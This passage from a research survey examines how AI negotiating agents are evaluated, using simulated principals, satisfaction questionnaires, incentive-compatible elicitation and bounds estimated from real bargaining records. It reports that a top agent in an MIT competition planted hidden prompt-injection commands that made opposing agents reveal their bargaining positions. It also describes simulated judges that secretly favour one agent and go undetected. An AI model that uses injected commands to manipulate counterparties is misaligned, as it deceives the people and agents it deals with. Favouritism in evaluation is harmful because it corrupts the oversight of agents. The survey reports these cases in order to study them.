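| Ratings of the conversation | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Style accounts for over 40% of the difference between 92.7 and 76.0, but excessive politeness may not matter much to someone evaluating deals. The 23-point gap in ratings matters more, because rating is most of what a simulated principal does when it judges deals.

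The simulators also made the agent's work easier, because they tended to supply all the details at once and seldom complained. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Four models trained specifically to imitate people made the agent's work harder, apparently because they had trouble following the instructions.

The simulators mostly rated the agent more generously than people did. GPT-5.1, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues examined closely, overrated the agent by 18% of the scale overall and was especially generous about how human it seemed, but it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. People considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's own automatic check to be successes, so that check could not replace a judge.

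The people in this study were also playing a role, pursuing assigned goals with no booking or refund of their own at stake. The index therefore measures how well a model imitates a person playing a customer, and the model may differ more from a real principal.

### Which simulator, and which people

Results also depend on the model that plays the customer. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the simulated customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and in 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, a gain large enough that evaluators would normally attribute it to a better agent.

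Seshadri and colleagues also had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempt 18 of the tasks, across six levels of difficulty. At each level, they compared the agent's success rate with simulated customers to its success rate with people, then averaged the gaps. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English, with an average gap of 11.7 points, and in 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an average gap of 20.3 points. Among participants under 35, the gap for Indians was as large as for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

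Part of the gap is probably a statistical artefact. Each task's difficulty level comes from five simulated runs, and an agent that solves a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing all five. The task would then count as impossible, and any success with people would look like an error in the simulation. This artefact can't explain the differences between groups, because Seshadri and colleagues compared every group with the same simulated results.

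Simulated conversations also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. In a sample of 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human customers, the agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated conversations but only 24.5% of the human ones. Human customers caused most of the failures in their conversations by misunderstanding something or following only part of the instructions. A developer who tested only with simulators would underestimate this problem, which an agent could reduce by asking better questions.

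### Planted favouritism

One response is to test simulators before relying on them, but the tests can also fail. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten faults in simulated users and checked whether four existing evaluation suites scored the faulty versions lower. The simulated users stood in for real people who had worked with agents on web apps, games and documents. Some faults changed the user's goal or removed requirements. One made the user approve broken work, and another made it favour one agent by excusing its errors and praising it more warmly.

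SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six faults, VISTA detected five, and the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none. All four suites missed the favouritism, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks. These suites mostly check whether a simulated user talks and acts like a real one, and a biased user can do both. Even VISTA's best measure nearly always rated groups of users who approved broken work above groups who didn't.

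Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' suite detected all ten faults, though this is less impressive than it sounds because they designed both the faults and the suite. To detect the favouritism, the suite ranked the agents by simulated users' reactions and compared that ranking with one based on real users' reactions. The favouritism lowered the agreement between the two rankings. Detecting it therefore required data on how real people had responded to the same agents. Even with that data, the measure barely beat chance when only a tenth of the simulated conversations were biased.

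This fault could easily arise by accident. Earlier research had found that language models tend to prefer their own output, and an evaluator might well use one model both as a negotiating agent and as the principal who judges it.

### From service desks to bargaining

These findings all concern customer service or joint work on a product, so applying them to bargaining is an inference. A customer and a service agent usually want the same outcome, whereas a counterparty in a negotiation gains from whatever the principal concedes. An overly agreeable simulated principal could plausibly approve a poor price without complaint and make a weak agent look adequate, but these studies did not test this.

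*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and models negotiate the sale of a house for which the buyer would pay up to $235,000 and the seller would accept $225,000. The median price between people was $230,000, halfway between those limits. When four small OpenAI models each negotiated with a copy of themselves, the median ranged from $225,000, which left the seller no surplus, to $228,500. Giving one side better alternatives or more time had no consistent effect on the price. These models would be poor stand-ins for a human buyer or seller. Stronger models can bargain harder than people do, as when GPT-5 took 60% of the surplus in negotiations with business students, so evaluators can't apply a standard correction for softness.

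### Stated and demonstrated preferences

Even a simulated principal that behaved perfectly would need the right preferences. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, the AI agent that learned a person's preferences from written instructions predicted 71% of that person's later choices, and the one that learned from past choices predicted 74%. Ellis and Huang analysed 267 of the 296 people who completed the experiment, excluding those who had pasted text into their instructions or written nothing informative.

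The choices had real stakes, because any one of them could determine the participant's bonus. The bonus could instead depend on a choice an AI agent had made for them, which gave participants a reason to write good instructions. They didn't know their later choices would be used to check the AI, so they had no reason to make those choices match their instructions.

An agent that knew nothing about the participant predicted 65% of the choices. Agents given the participant's instructions did six percentage points better, and those given thirteen past choices did nine points better. Much of the accuracy came from easy questions on which most people agree. The informed agents were right at least 95% of the time on these, but 66–69% of the time on hard questions. A standard economic model of risk, fitted to the same past choices, reached 75%, so the AI seems to have learned about as much from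 them as it could.

Choices gave better predictions than instructions for 46% of participants, while instructions gave better predictions for 28%. The advantage of choices was largest for people who often broke the rules of expected utility, the theory behind Nash's utility numbers. Such preferences may be harder to put into words.

When a person's instructions and past choices led to different predictions, Claude Opus 4.5, given both, followed the instructions in 67% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Two simulated principals built from the same information about one person can therefore have different preferences, depending on which model is used.

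### Estimating what something is worth to one person

An evaluator judging a deal needs amounts, such as what early delivery is worth to this buyer, and lotteries don't supply them. In *Pay What LLM Wants*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether three language models could predict what each of 522 South Koreans said they would pay for an art exhibition and a concert. The models were given each person's answers to 65 questions about background, tastes and habits. Their predictions matched the person's stated amount exactly in 4–34% of cases, depending on the model and the set-up. Adding a written life story or more elaborate prompts hardly helped. The models did better at reproducing how characteristics relate to stated amounts across the whole group.

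An exact match is a harsh test, since a slightly wrong prediction might still be good enough to judge a deal. The scenarios were also hypothetical, so people may have named amounts they wouldn't have paid. A direct test would combine the real stakes in Ellis and Huang with the goods in Choi and colleagues, since neither study had both. The model would estimate the most a person would pay for an item, the person would state their own limit, and a price would then be drawn at random. The person would buy at that price if it didn't exceed their stated limit. Because the stated limit affects whether they buy but not what they pay, they do best by stating it honestly.

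Models may also misjudge values in a consistent direction. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between travel options for users and inferred willingness to pay from the choices. If a sea view sways the choice as much as a $30 discount does, its implied value is $30. The implied values were generally higher than those economists had measured in people, and they changed with the prompt. A simulated buyer with this bias would approve overpriced deals.

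Richer data about a person makes a simulation of them more accurate, but by less than the headline figures suggest. A digital twin is a model that imitates a specific person using a long record of their answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites twins built from interviews that matched people's survey answers 83% as well as people matched their own when asked again. A model given only demographic facts reached 74%. In economic games, the task closest to bargaining, the twins reached 66%. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an average correlation of only 0.20 between twins' answers and those of the people they imitate.

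Accuracy can be high even when correlation is low. If 80% of people would accept an offer, a model that always predicts acceptance is right 80% of the time but identifies none of the people who would refuse.

*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu et al., 2025) has the same problem. Forty people shopped with Amazon's AI assistant, and their digital twins then repeated the tasks. The twins scored 0.9 out of 1 for matching the people's decisions on whether to buy, but everyone in the human group had bought something, so a script that always bought would have scored at least as well. A twin chose the same product as a person in only 1.3% of cases, though many of the mismatches may have been close substitutes. The twins also reported less satisfaction with their choices than the people did, so simulated judges aren't always more generous than real ones.

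### Ranking agents without knowing individuals

The best argument for simulated principals is that an evaluator often wants to compare agents, which doesn't require knowing what any one person thinks. Simulation is cheap, and it lets the evaluator test every agent with the same principals under the same conditions, as often as they like. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this use with 530 people from 52 countries, who talked with four chat models and ranked them. GPT-4o then played each person, using that person's profile and description of their values.

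Across all participants, the simulated scores for the four models correlated with the human scores at 0.98–0.99, but the match for individuals was poor. Simulated users agreed with their human counterparts on about 56% of pairs of models when they held their own conversations, and on 61% when they read the person's actual conversations. Guessing would give 50%, and people's own rankings agreed with their own ratings on about 79% of pairs. The high correlation rests on only four models, and the simulated users who read the human conversations swapped the top two, which people had rated less than two points apart on a 100-point scale. Simulation could therefore distinguish clearly different models, but it could not reliably rank close ones.

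A group ranking can survive many individual errors if the errors don't favour any agent. Suppose 60% of people prefer agent A to agent B, and each simulated person gives the right answer 55% of the time, whichever agent the real person prefers. The simulated vote for A is then

0.60 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.51

so with enough simulated people, A still wins. But if the simulator also switches one in twenty of its votes for A to B, A's share falls to 48.5% and the ranking reverses. Favouritism too slight to notice in any single conversation can thus decide the result.

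### Which claims need which evidence

*Personality engineering with AI agents* makes a similar defence of simulation for negotiation research. This 2026 paper recommends treating negotiations between AI systems as informative about human ones without treating the two as interchangeable, and using smaller human samples to correct the differences. One standard way to do this is

corrected average = h + λ(S − s)

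where h is the average rating from a sample of real people, s is the average from those people's twins, and S is the average from a much larger set of twins from the same population. The weight λ depends on how closely twins and people agree. Suppose people rate an agent's deals 3.8, their twins rate them 4.3, and the larger set of twins averages 4.2. With λ = 1, the corrected average is 3.7.

The correction removes the twins' general bias, but it saves little human effort unless the twins track individuals well. With very many twins and the best λ, the variance of the estimate is 1 − r² times what the human sample alone would give, where r is the correlation between twins and people. At a correlation of 0.20, it takes 96 people with twins to match the precision of 100 people without them, while at 0.70 it takes 51. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) makes the same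 distinction, using the example of twins that reached 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of the human benchmark. That accuracy doesn't establish how much human measurement the twins could replace.

Some checks need no human sample. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) borrows them from economists who study stated preferences. Support for a project should fall as its cost rises, and willingness to pay should rise with income and with the amount of the good offered. When models voted on a tax to benefit a watershed, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes every time, even at $3,000 a year for five years on an income of $75,000. Claude Sonnet 5's support fell to zero at that price. These tests can rule out a simulated principal but can't show that it matches real people, because a model that doubled everyone's true valuations would pass them all.

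The amount of human evidence an evaluator needs depends on the claim. For claims about people, Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Agent A beats agent B with these simulated principals | Repeated runs, preferably with several models playing the principal |
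| People would prefer A to B | A ranking of the same agents by real people, on a varied sample of tasks |
| Agents satisfy 70% of people | Ratings from people and their simulated counterparts, compared separately for each group of users |
| This deal was good for this person | Predictions for individuals that match their own paid choices between deals |

*PRISM-X* meets the standard for the second claim when the chat models being compared differ clearly in how much people liked them. The closest evidence for the last claim is Ellis and Huang's 74%, which comes from choices between lotteries far simpler than a negotiated deal.

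## Asking principals about the deal afterwards

Only the person who has to live with a deal has direct access to the preferences that make it good or bad. An evaluator can ask that person after the negotiation, as Anthropic did in a survey after Project Deal, instead of predicting those preferences. The answer can reflect things that no value card or written profile mentions, such as a dislike of haggling or a wish to stay on good terms with a supplier. This partly answers Clyman and Tripp's objection, since the evaluator no longer has to assume that people wanted only money.

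But a principal knows only their own preferences, and the evaluator needs both parties'. The buyer who paid $500 for the machine knows they would have paid $700, but not that the seller would have accepted $450 or could have delivered early for another $50. They can judge whether the deal was better than none, but they have to guess whether a better one was available. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu point out in *What do people value when they negotiate?* that real negotiations rarely end with both sides revealing their limits, so people generally judge their own success by intuition.

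### The Subjective Value Inventory

Curhan and colleagues define subjective value as the social and emotional consequences of a negotiation. To identify these, they asked 103 students, members of the public and professional negotiators to recall one business and one personal negotiation and list everything that had mattered to them. The answers fell into 20 categories, from money to saving face. People mentioned the terms of the deal most often, but those who listed both terms and other factors rated the two as about equally important, with averages of 5.38 and 5.31 on a seven-point scale for business negotiations.

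Next, 15 negotiation experts sorted 40 cards with examples from these categories into piles. The cards that were often piled together formed four groups. Curhan and colleagues then drafted more than 60 questions, used the answers of 141 students to choose the best 16, and checked the four-part structure with another 272 students. The resulting questionnaire, the Subjective Value Inventory, appeared in 2006 and has four questions on each part.

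| Part | What the questions cover | Correlation with points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Satisfaction with the terms and with the balance between the two sides | 0.25 |
| Self | Losing face, feeling competent, acting on one's principles | −0.06 |
| Process | Whether the counterparty listened and the process was fair | 0.16 |
| Relationship | Trust in the counterparty and prospects for working together | 0.05 |

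The correlations come from a test in which 104 business students negotiated the sale of recycling equipment for points. Only the first differs clearly from zero, and even there, differences in points account for only about 6% of the variation in how students felt about their outcome (0.25 squared). The correlation may be weak partly because Curhan and colleagues scored each student relative to others in the same role, and the students probably didn't know how those others had done.

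The ratings did predict what the students did later. Near the end of the course, students rated their former counterparties as possible teammates for a graded exercise, and the instructor used their answers to form the teams. Students who had reported higher subjective value were keener to team up with the same person (a standardised coefficient of 0.42), while their points made almost no difference (0.05). Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010) studied two rounds of bargaining and found that good feelings after the first round predicted better economic results in the second, even after accounting for those in the first (*The objective value of subjective value*).

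In *Getting Off on the Right Foot*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff (2009) followed people for a year after they negotiated job offers. Those who felt better about the negotiation were more satisfied with their pay and their job a year later, and less inclined to leave. The economic terms they won had no apparent effect on any of these outcomes.

Feelings about a negotiation can predict job satisfaction without measuring the quality of the job offer better than salary does. A considerate employer may both negotiate pleasantly and be pleasant to work for, in which case good feelings would predict satisfaction even though the negotiation didn't cause it. And an extra $5,000 a year is worth having even if it doesn't make someone like their job more.

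The questionnaire also fits less well when an AI agent does the bargaining. A principal who has seen only the final terms can say whether they are satisfied with those terms, but can hardly say whether the counterparty listened or whether they themselves lost face. About half the questions would need rewriting, perhaps to ask whether the agent understood what the principal wanted and checked with them before committing.

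### When satisfaction and gains diverge

Suppose two buyers want the same machine. One offers $500 and the seller accepts at once. The other offers $480, haggles and pays $510. The first buyer got the better price but may well be less satisfied, because the quick acceptance suggests that a lower offer would have worked. As Kray and Gelfand explain in *Relief versus Regret*, having a first offer accepted makes people imagine how they could have done better, which lowers their satisfaction. Researchers have found this effect in written scenarios and in a simulated negotiation, even when people whose first offers were accepted did as well as the others or better.

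The first buyer's suspicion is reasonable, since a seller who accepts immediately probably would have taken less. The rating is still a poor guide to which buyer did better. Ranking AI agents by customer satisfaction is therefore a problem, because an agent that haggled just for show before settling at $500 could score higher than one that got the same price in a single message.

Learning how the other side feels has a similar effect. In *The Bittersweet Feeling of Success*, Leigh Thompson, Kathleen Valley and Roderick Kramer reported in 1995 that negotiators felt less successful when they learned that their opponents were pleased rather than disappointed. This makes sense if price is the only issue, because a delighted seller suggests that the buyer overpaid. With several issues, the seller's delight can be misleading. Early delivery at $585 leaves both parties $35 better off than late delivery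 at $500, but the buyer might be less happy with it after seeing how pleased the seller is.

Charles Naquin also found in 2003 that people who bargained over more issues tended to be less satisfied with the result, apparently because they could think of more ways it might have been better. Yet extra issues allow the parties to create value. Curhan and colleagues cite further experiments in which ambitious targets improved people's results but lowered their satisfaction. An evaluator who relied on satisfaction could therefore mark an agent down for doing things that helped its principal.

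In all these cases, people compare the deal with one they imagine. An evaluator can partly avoid this by asking both parties whether they would have preferred a specific alternative, such as early delivery at $585. This question is also the test for inefficiency that doesn't require utility numbers.

### Preferring an adviser to a delegate

People may also prefer a way of using AI that earns them less. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play the chip-trading game three times in groups of three, with assigned values and a bonus that depended on their gains. In each game, the whole group could use one kind of AI help. An adviser recommended a move, which the player could change. A coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A delegate made the move itself, and the player could read its reasons but not stop it. Players chose on each turn whether to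 use the help, and the others couldn't see their choice.

All three kinds of help ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In simulations, groups of agents using this model reached 59.5% of the maximum surplus, while groups of people without AI reached 53.7% in the earlier study. This comparison was deliberately left out of the instructions. After the three games, the players said which kind of help they would choose if they played again. The last column of the table can be calculated from the number of accepted trades and their average value.

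| Kind of help | Share who would choose it | Group surplus compared with people without AI | Average gain per player per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44.0% | +0.6 points | $3.92 |
| Coach | 15.2% | +2.6 points | $4.32 |
| Delegate | 19.3% | +8.4 points | $4.64 |
| None | 21.4% | | |

Only access to the delegate raised group surplus significantly (p = 0.033), and the effect is no longer significant after correcting for three comparisons (p = 0.10). Relying on 72 groups from the earlier study also weakens the evidence, although Zhu and colleagues checked that the recruitment, pay and game were the same.

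Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". People who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29% of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger, and only 30.5% of those who consulted the coach revised their draft. Going by their own figures, though, this seems to explain little of the gap between adviser and delegate. Accepted trades that began with AI help created almost the same surplus in both, $3.20 with the adviser and $3.29 with the delegate. Trades people proposed on their own created $2.68 in adviser games and $3.11 in delegate games, and there were more of them in delegate games. These unaided trades account for nearly nine-tenths of the difference in surplus. Zhu and colleagues consider whether the delegate improved the offers people made themselves, and whether better bargainers kept control when the alternative was to hand it over completely.

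The people who preferred the adviser may have been mistaken, but they had little chance to learn which kind of help earned more. Group surplus varied between games with a standard deviation of about 21 points. If results in different games were independent, a group would do better with the adviser than with the delegate about two times in five, even if the delegate was 8 points better on average. Uncertainty about the AI's ability may also have affected their preference, since players who trusted AI more beforehand used it more.

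Other evidence suggests that some people value control for its own sake. One player who chose the adviser wrote, "I also like that I still have full control." The average gain was only 72 cents a game higher with access to the delegate, which someone could reasonably give up to make their own decisions. Zhu and colleagues favour an explanation from earlier research on algorithm aversion, which found that people accept an algorithm's help more readily if they can modify its output, even when their changes make the result worse. That explanation fits the behaviour well, but it doesn't establish whether people overrate their changes or simply like making them.

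Some players may also have been right about their own earnings. In delegate games, those who never used the delegate to make an offer gained an average of 21.8% of the group's maximum surplus, while those who used it gained 20.1%. More skilled players may have chosen to play by hand, so this doesn't show that using the delegate lowered earnings. Still, handing over control could benefit the group without benefiting the person who does it. The set-up also disadvantaged the adviser, because the AI took about 11 seconds to respond and players had only 60 seconds for each proposal. In a slower negotiation, players using the adviser might earn more.

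Zhu and colleagues call the pattern a misalignment between preference and performance. They measure performance by the value of the chips, and no one's value card included control. For people who enjoy making their own decisions, the adviser could be the better choice even if it earns them less.

### When AI agents fill in the questionnaire

Subjective value has also become part of the score in contests between AI agents. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes an MIT competition in which people wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated over a used chair, a flat rental and an employment contract. Each agent met every other in both roles, in about 116,000 negotiations overall. The organisers scored the value an agent claimed, the value it helped create, the number of messages it needed and its counterparty's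 subjective value.

The counterparties were also AI agents, and they filled in the Subjective Value Inventory. No human principal had a stake in these deals or rated them. The score also measures the impression an agent left on the other side rather than its own principal's satisfaction, though that impression could matter to a principal who wants to deal with the same supplier again.

Agents with warmer instructions received better ratings and closed more deals, but claimed less value in the deals they closed. One of the best agents at claiming value used prompt injection. Its messages contained hidden commands that made opponents reveal their bargaining positions. The agent ranked in the bottom 12% for its counterparties' subjective value. A human who noticed the hidden commands would probably have been annoyed too.

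To check the ratings, Vaccaro and colleagues took 228 questionnaires from a separate study in which people had negotiated with other people or with AI. They gave an AI system each transcript and had it fill in the questionnaire as if it were the person who had negotiated. The correlation between the AI's ratings and the human ones was 0.576, so the AI's ratings account for about a third of the variation in the human ones. That is useful for comparing agents over hundreds of negotiations, but too weak to show how someone felt about a particular deal.

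In the check, the AI system that read the transcripts had no strategy to follow, whereas the agents in the competition gave their ratings under instructions written to help them win. An agent told to be suspicious or demanding might answer the questionnaire that way too. The correlation also would not reveal an AI that consistently rated too generously, as simulated customers often do, because correlation ignores the general level of the ratings.

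### A score fitted to onlookers' judgements

Another approach uses human judgements once, to set the weights in a formula, and then applies the formula to any number of deals. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) do this in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*. Their benchmark, AgoraBench, covers nine market settings, including monopoly, payment by instalments and sellers with a bad reputation. It scores the buyer as follows:

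MERIT = 1.01·CS + 0.88·NP + 1.10·AR

Consumer surplus (CS) is the buyer's share of the surplus, treating the seller's cost as the lowest price the seller would accept. Negotiation power (NP) is the drop from the asking price to the final price, divided by the gap between the asking price and the seller's cost. Acquisition ratio (AR) measures how similar the item bought is to the item wanted, using a language model's numerical representations of the two.

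Oh and colleagues fitted MERIT's weights to the choices of 180 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers read pairs of negotiations between AI systems and chose the better one in each pair. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the formula scored 0.80 at predicting their choices, and profit alone scored 0.68, so the workers cared about more than profit. But they hadn't wanted the goods and wouldn't have to pay for them, so MERIT reflects what onlookers consider good bargaining, which may differ from what the buyer wants.

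The second term shows why this matters, because it has the same problem as discounts from the asking price. Suppose a buyer with a limit of $700 gets the machine for $500 from a seller whose cost is $450. MERIT is 2.67 if the seller first asked $800 and 2.72 if the seller first asked $1,000, although the buyer gains $200 either way. With the higher asking price, the buyer could pay $508 and still score 2.67.

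Oh and colleagues also put MERIT into the agents' prompts as feedback, which raised their scores. GPT-5.1's average in single-product negotiations, for example, rose from 1.85 to 2.03. This shows that models can use the formula to bargain in ways that score higher. To find out whether buyers would be better off, researchers would have to ask people who were buying something for themselves.

### Making honest answers pay

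A principal who knows exactly what they want may still not say so, to protect their position in the next negotiation or to defend their choice of agent. The random-price purchase suggested earlier as a test of models' estimates gives them a reason to be honest. It comes from a procedure that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964. Suppose the evaluator wants to know what early delivery is worth to the buyer, and its true value to them is $120.

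1. The buyer states the most they would pay for early delivery.
2. The evaluator draws a price at random, for example between $0 and $200.
3. If the price is no higher than the stated amount, the buyer pays the drawn price and gets early delivery.
4. If the price is higher, the buyer pays nothing more and the machine comes late.

If the buyer says $150 when the true value is $120, the lie matters only when the price falls between those two figures. At $140, for example, the buyer has to buy and loses $20. If the buyer says $90, the lie matters only when the price falls between $90 and $120. At $100, for example, the buyer misses a gain of $20. The buyer therefore can't gain from either kind of lie and may lose.

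The incentive is weak for small errors, though. If the stated amount is wrong by d and prices are equally likely anywhere from 0 to R, the price falls in the costly range with probability d/R, and the average loss there is d/2. The expected loss is

d² / (2R)

With R at $200, an error of $30 costs $2.25 on average and an error of $5 costs about 6 cents. A buyer may not think greater precision is worth the effort.

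The evaluator can question the seller at the same time, using one random price for both. Early delivery then goes ahead only if the price is at least what the seller requires and at most what the buyer would pay. Neither can influence the price, so honesty is still best for both. If the buyer says $120 and the seller says $50, the evaluator learns that late delivery wasted $70, whatever price comes up. This doesn't contradict the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, because some worthwhile trades still fail, as early delivery would here if the price were $150.

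The same procedure could help explain why people preferred the adviser in the chip-trading game. Researchers could show players the average gains with each kind of help and then ask how much they would pay to have the adviser instead of the delegate. Anyone who believed the figures and still preferred the adviser would be giving up 72 cents a game for control, plus whatever they were willing to pay.

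The procedure works only if people understand it. In 2014, Timothy Cason and Charles Plott tested it with a card that they would buy back for $2, so they knew exactly what it was worth to its owner. Many participants still stated the wrong amount, apparently because they thought they would receive the price they named, as in an ordinary sale. Practice rounds and worked examples can reduce such mistakes, but they can't help a principal who, like the person looking for a flat, doesn't yet know what the options are worth to them.

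Asking a buyer about a deal after the purchase can also overstate their gain, because people tend to value things more once they own them. In a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, people who had received a mug wanted about twice as much to part with it as others would pay to get one. To measure the gain from a whole deal, an evaluator could ask the buyer to name the smallest payment they would accept to cancel it, then draw a payment at random and cancel the deal if it was at least that large. The buyer who paid $500 for a machine worth $700 to them should say $200. If owning the machine led them to demand $400, the evaluator would record twice the gain.

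The buyer's situation may also have changed. After installing the new machine and selling the old one, they might honestly need $400 to give up the new one, because they would have to pay for its removal and find a replacement. That $400 is the cost of undoing the deal now, which can be much more than the buyer gained by making it.

Asking before the negotiation avoids both problems. The buyer could state their limits for late and early delivery, and the evaluator could keep the answers from the agent and the counterparty. To give the buyer a reason to answer honestly, there would have to be a small chance that a sale at a random price replaced the negotiation. But a buyer who has just put a value on early delivery is more likely to mention it to the agent, so the agent may get this buyer a better deal than it would get a buyer who wasn't asked. Evaluators could measure this effect by asking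 a random half of the buyers beforehand and comparing the two halves' deals.

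## Estimating hidden values from records of real bargaining

Asking people about their limits can change how they bargain, and their answers may be wrong. Economists can avoid both problems by inferring people's values from what they accepted and refused in recorded negotiations where their own money was at stake.

A single reply to an offer reveals little about a seller's limit, but replies from many sellers can show roughly how their limits are distributed. Suppose 100 sellers of similar machines each receive an offer of $500. Forty accept, so their limits are at most $500, and 30 walk away, so theirs are at least $500. The other 30 make a counter-offer and could have limits on either side of $500. Between 40% and 70% of sellers therefore have limits of $500 or less. Offers at other prices give ranges in the same way, and together these ranges bound the distribution of sellers' limits.

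The calculation requires that buyers' offers don't depend on the seller's limit. If buyers offered $500 mainly to sellers who looked desperate, the 40% would mostly reflect desperate sellers.

Philip Haile and Elie Tamer introduced this kind of reasoning for auctions in 2003. They assumed only that bidders never bid more than an item is worth to them and never let someone else win at a price they would be willing to beat. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes the result as trading an exact answer for a range that rests on weak, credible assumptions.

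### Used cars: an auction, then a telephone call

Larsen applied the method to bargaining, using about 265,000 attempts to sell a used car at six American auction houses between 2007 and 2010. The buyers were all car dealers. The sellers were also dealers in about half of the attempts, and banks, rental companies or other large fleet owners in the rest.

Each seller sets a secret reserve price, and dealers then bid until only one remains. If the bidding stops below the reserve, the highest bidder can bargain. The auction house phones the seller, who can accept the auction price, quit or name a higher price. It then phones the buyer with the answer. Few pairs bargain for long, and among cars sold by dealers, three quarters of attempts ended with the seller's first reply.

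Larsen estimated the buyers' values from the auction. A bidder has no reason to drop out before the price reaches what the car is worth to them, or to stay in after that. The auction therefore ends when the bidder with the second-highest value gives up, and the price equals that value. If F(v) is the share of dealers who value a car at v or less, then with n bidders the share of auctions that end at v or less is

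n·F(v)ⁿ⁻¹ − (n − 1)·F(v)ⁿ

With two bidders, the probability that an auction ends at or below v is 2F(v) − F(v)², where F(v) is the share of dealers who value the car at v or less. So if 75% of two-bidder auctions end at $6,000 or less, half of all dealers value the car at $6,000 or less. Larsen took the number of bidders from the auction houses' logs, which show about three on average, and found that the results hardly depend on that number.

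Larsen first adjusted the prices for each car's model, age, mileage and other recorded features. Dealers can also see features that are missing from the data, such as dents. Because these tend to raise or lower a car's reserve price and auction price together, Larsen could estimate their effect too.

The estimates of sellers' limits came from their replies to the auction price, as in the example with 100 sellers. When the auction price was $1,000 below what the car's features predicted, between 56% and 80% of sellers had limits at or below that price. The range is wide because some sellers countered and some buyers declined to bargain, and neither choice shows whether the seller's limit was above the price.

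To calculate the gains, Larsen also needed to know which pairs traded. The records show how often a sale followed each combination of reserve price and auction price, so Larsen could estimate this without working out anyone's strategy, but had to assume that dealers followed the same equilibrium throughout the data. Larsen then compared the actual bargaining with trade under full information and with the best feasible procedure. These are the results for cars sold by dealers.

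| | Full information | Best feasible | Actual bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain per negotiation | $2,442–5,045 | $2,397–5,029 | $1,993–3,933 |
| Negotiations that end in a sale | 82–87% | 70–83% | 65% |

The ranges in the first row are wide because the sellers' limits are uncertain, but that uncertainty affects all three columns in much the same way, so the differences between columns can be estimated more precisely. Gains from actual bargaining were $422–1,139 lower than under full information, a loss of 17–23% of the possible gains. For fleet owners' cars, the loss was 12–20%. The earlier figure, that 17–24% of negotiations failed although both sides could have gained, comes from the same comparison.

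Private information alone accounts for the unavoidable shortfall of $9–59 per car, which is at most about a seventh of the loss. In the earlier example, where buyers' and sellers' values were spread evenly over the same range, the unavoidable loss was 16%. In the car market, most sellers' limits are well below what buyers would pay, so there is less reason to doubt that a sale makes sense. The sales that the best feasible procedure would miss are also worth little.

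This doesn't mean that the dealers bargained badly. Larsen suggests that they may have settled into an inefficient equilibrium, or that alternating offers are a poor procedure even when people use them well. The benchmark may also be out of reach for any practical procedure, because it assumes that everyone knows how values are distributed. Larsen adds that many of these obstacles might disappear if the parties had full information, so private information may still be the underlying cause.

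The estimates also show roughly how buyers and sellers divided the gains, which can't be determined from a price alone. Buyers gained an average of $822–845 per negotiation and sellers gained $1,171–3,088, so buyers got less than half of the total, between 21% and 42%.

These figures depend on the auction held before the bargaining, because it selects the dealer who wants the car most. Larsen estimates that if sellers had bargained with a randomly chosen dealer instead, 39–45% of the possible gains would have been lost.

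### Telephones on eBay

Most bargaining doesn't follow an auction. Freyberger and Larsen therefore developed bounds that need only the offers, and applied them to eBay negotiations from 2012 and 2013. The records come from a dataset that Backus, Blake, Larsen and colleagues (2020) released with *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*. The dataset covers 88 million listings, of which more than 25 million led to bargaining. Freyberger and Larsen used 36 products that had a bar code and at least 200 usable negotiations each. In these negotiations, the seller posted a list price, the buyer made an offer, and each side could make up to three offers.

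One of the products was a popular used mobile phone that usually sold for about $225. Of its 1,147 negotiations, 27.6% ended in a sale. If we assume only that people accept and refuse offers rationally, the share of buyer-seller pairs who could have gained from a sale could be anywhere from 27.6% to 100%. To narrow this range, Freyberger and Larsen made assumptions about first offers.

Suppose two sellers both list the phone at $300. One buyer first offers $200, and that pair eventually trades. Another buyer first offers $290, but the talks fail. Freyberger and Larsen prefer to assume that, at the same list price, a pair with a higher first offer has at least as much to gain from trading as a pair with a lower one. The $200 pair traded, so they must have had something to gain. Under this assumption the $290 pair did too, so they missed a worthwhile sale. The table shows how the minimum number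 of missed sales rises as the assumptions get stronger.

| Assumption, besides rational acceptance and refusal | Pairs who could gain, at least | Worthwhile sales missed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 0% |
| At a given list price, a higher first offer means a higher buyer's value and makes a joint gain more likely | 27.0% | 0% |
| At a given list price, a higher first offer means a higher buyer's value and a joint gain at least as large | 50.8% | 46% |
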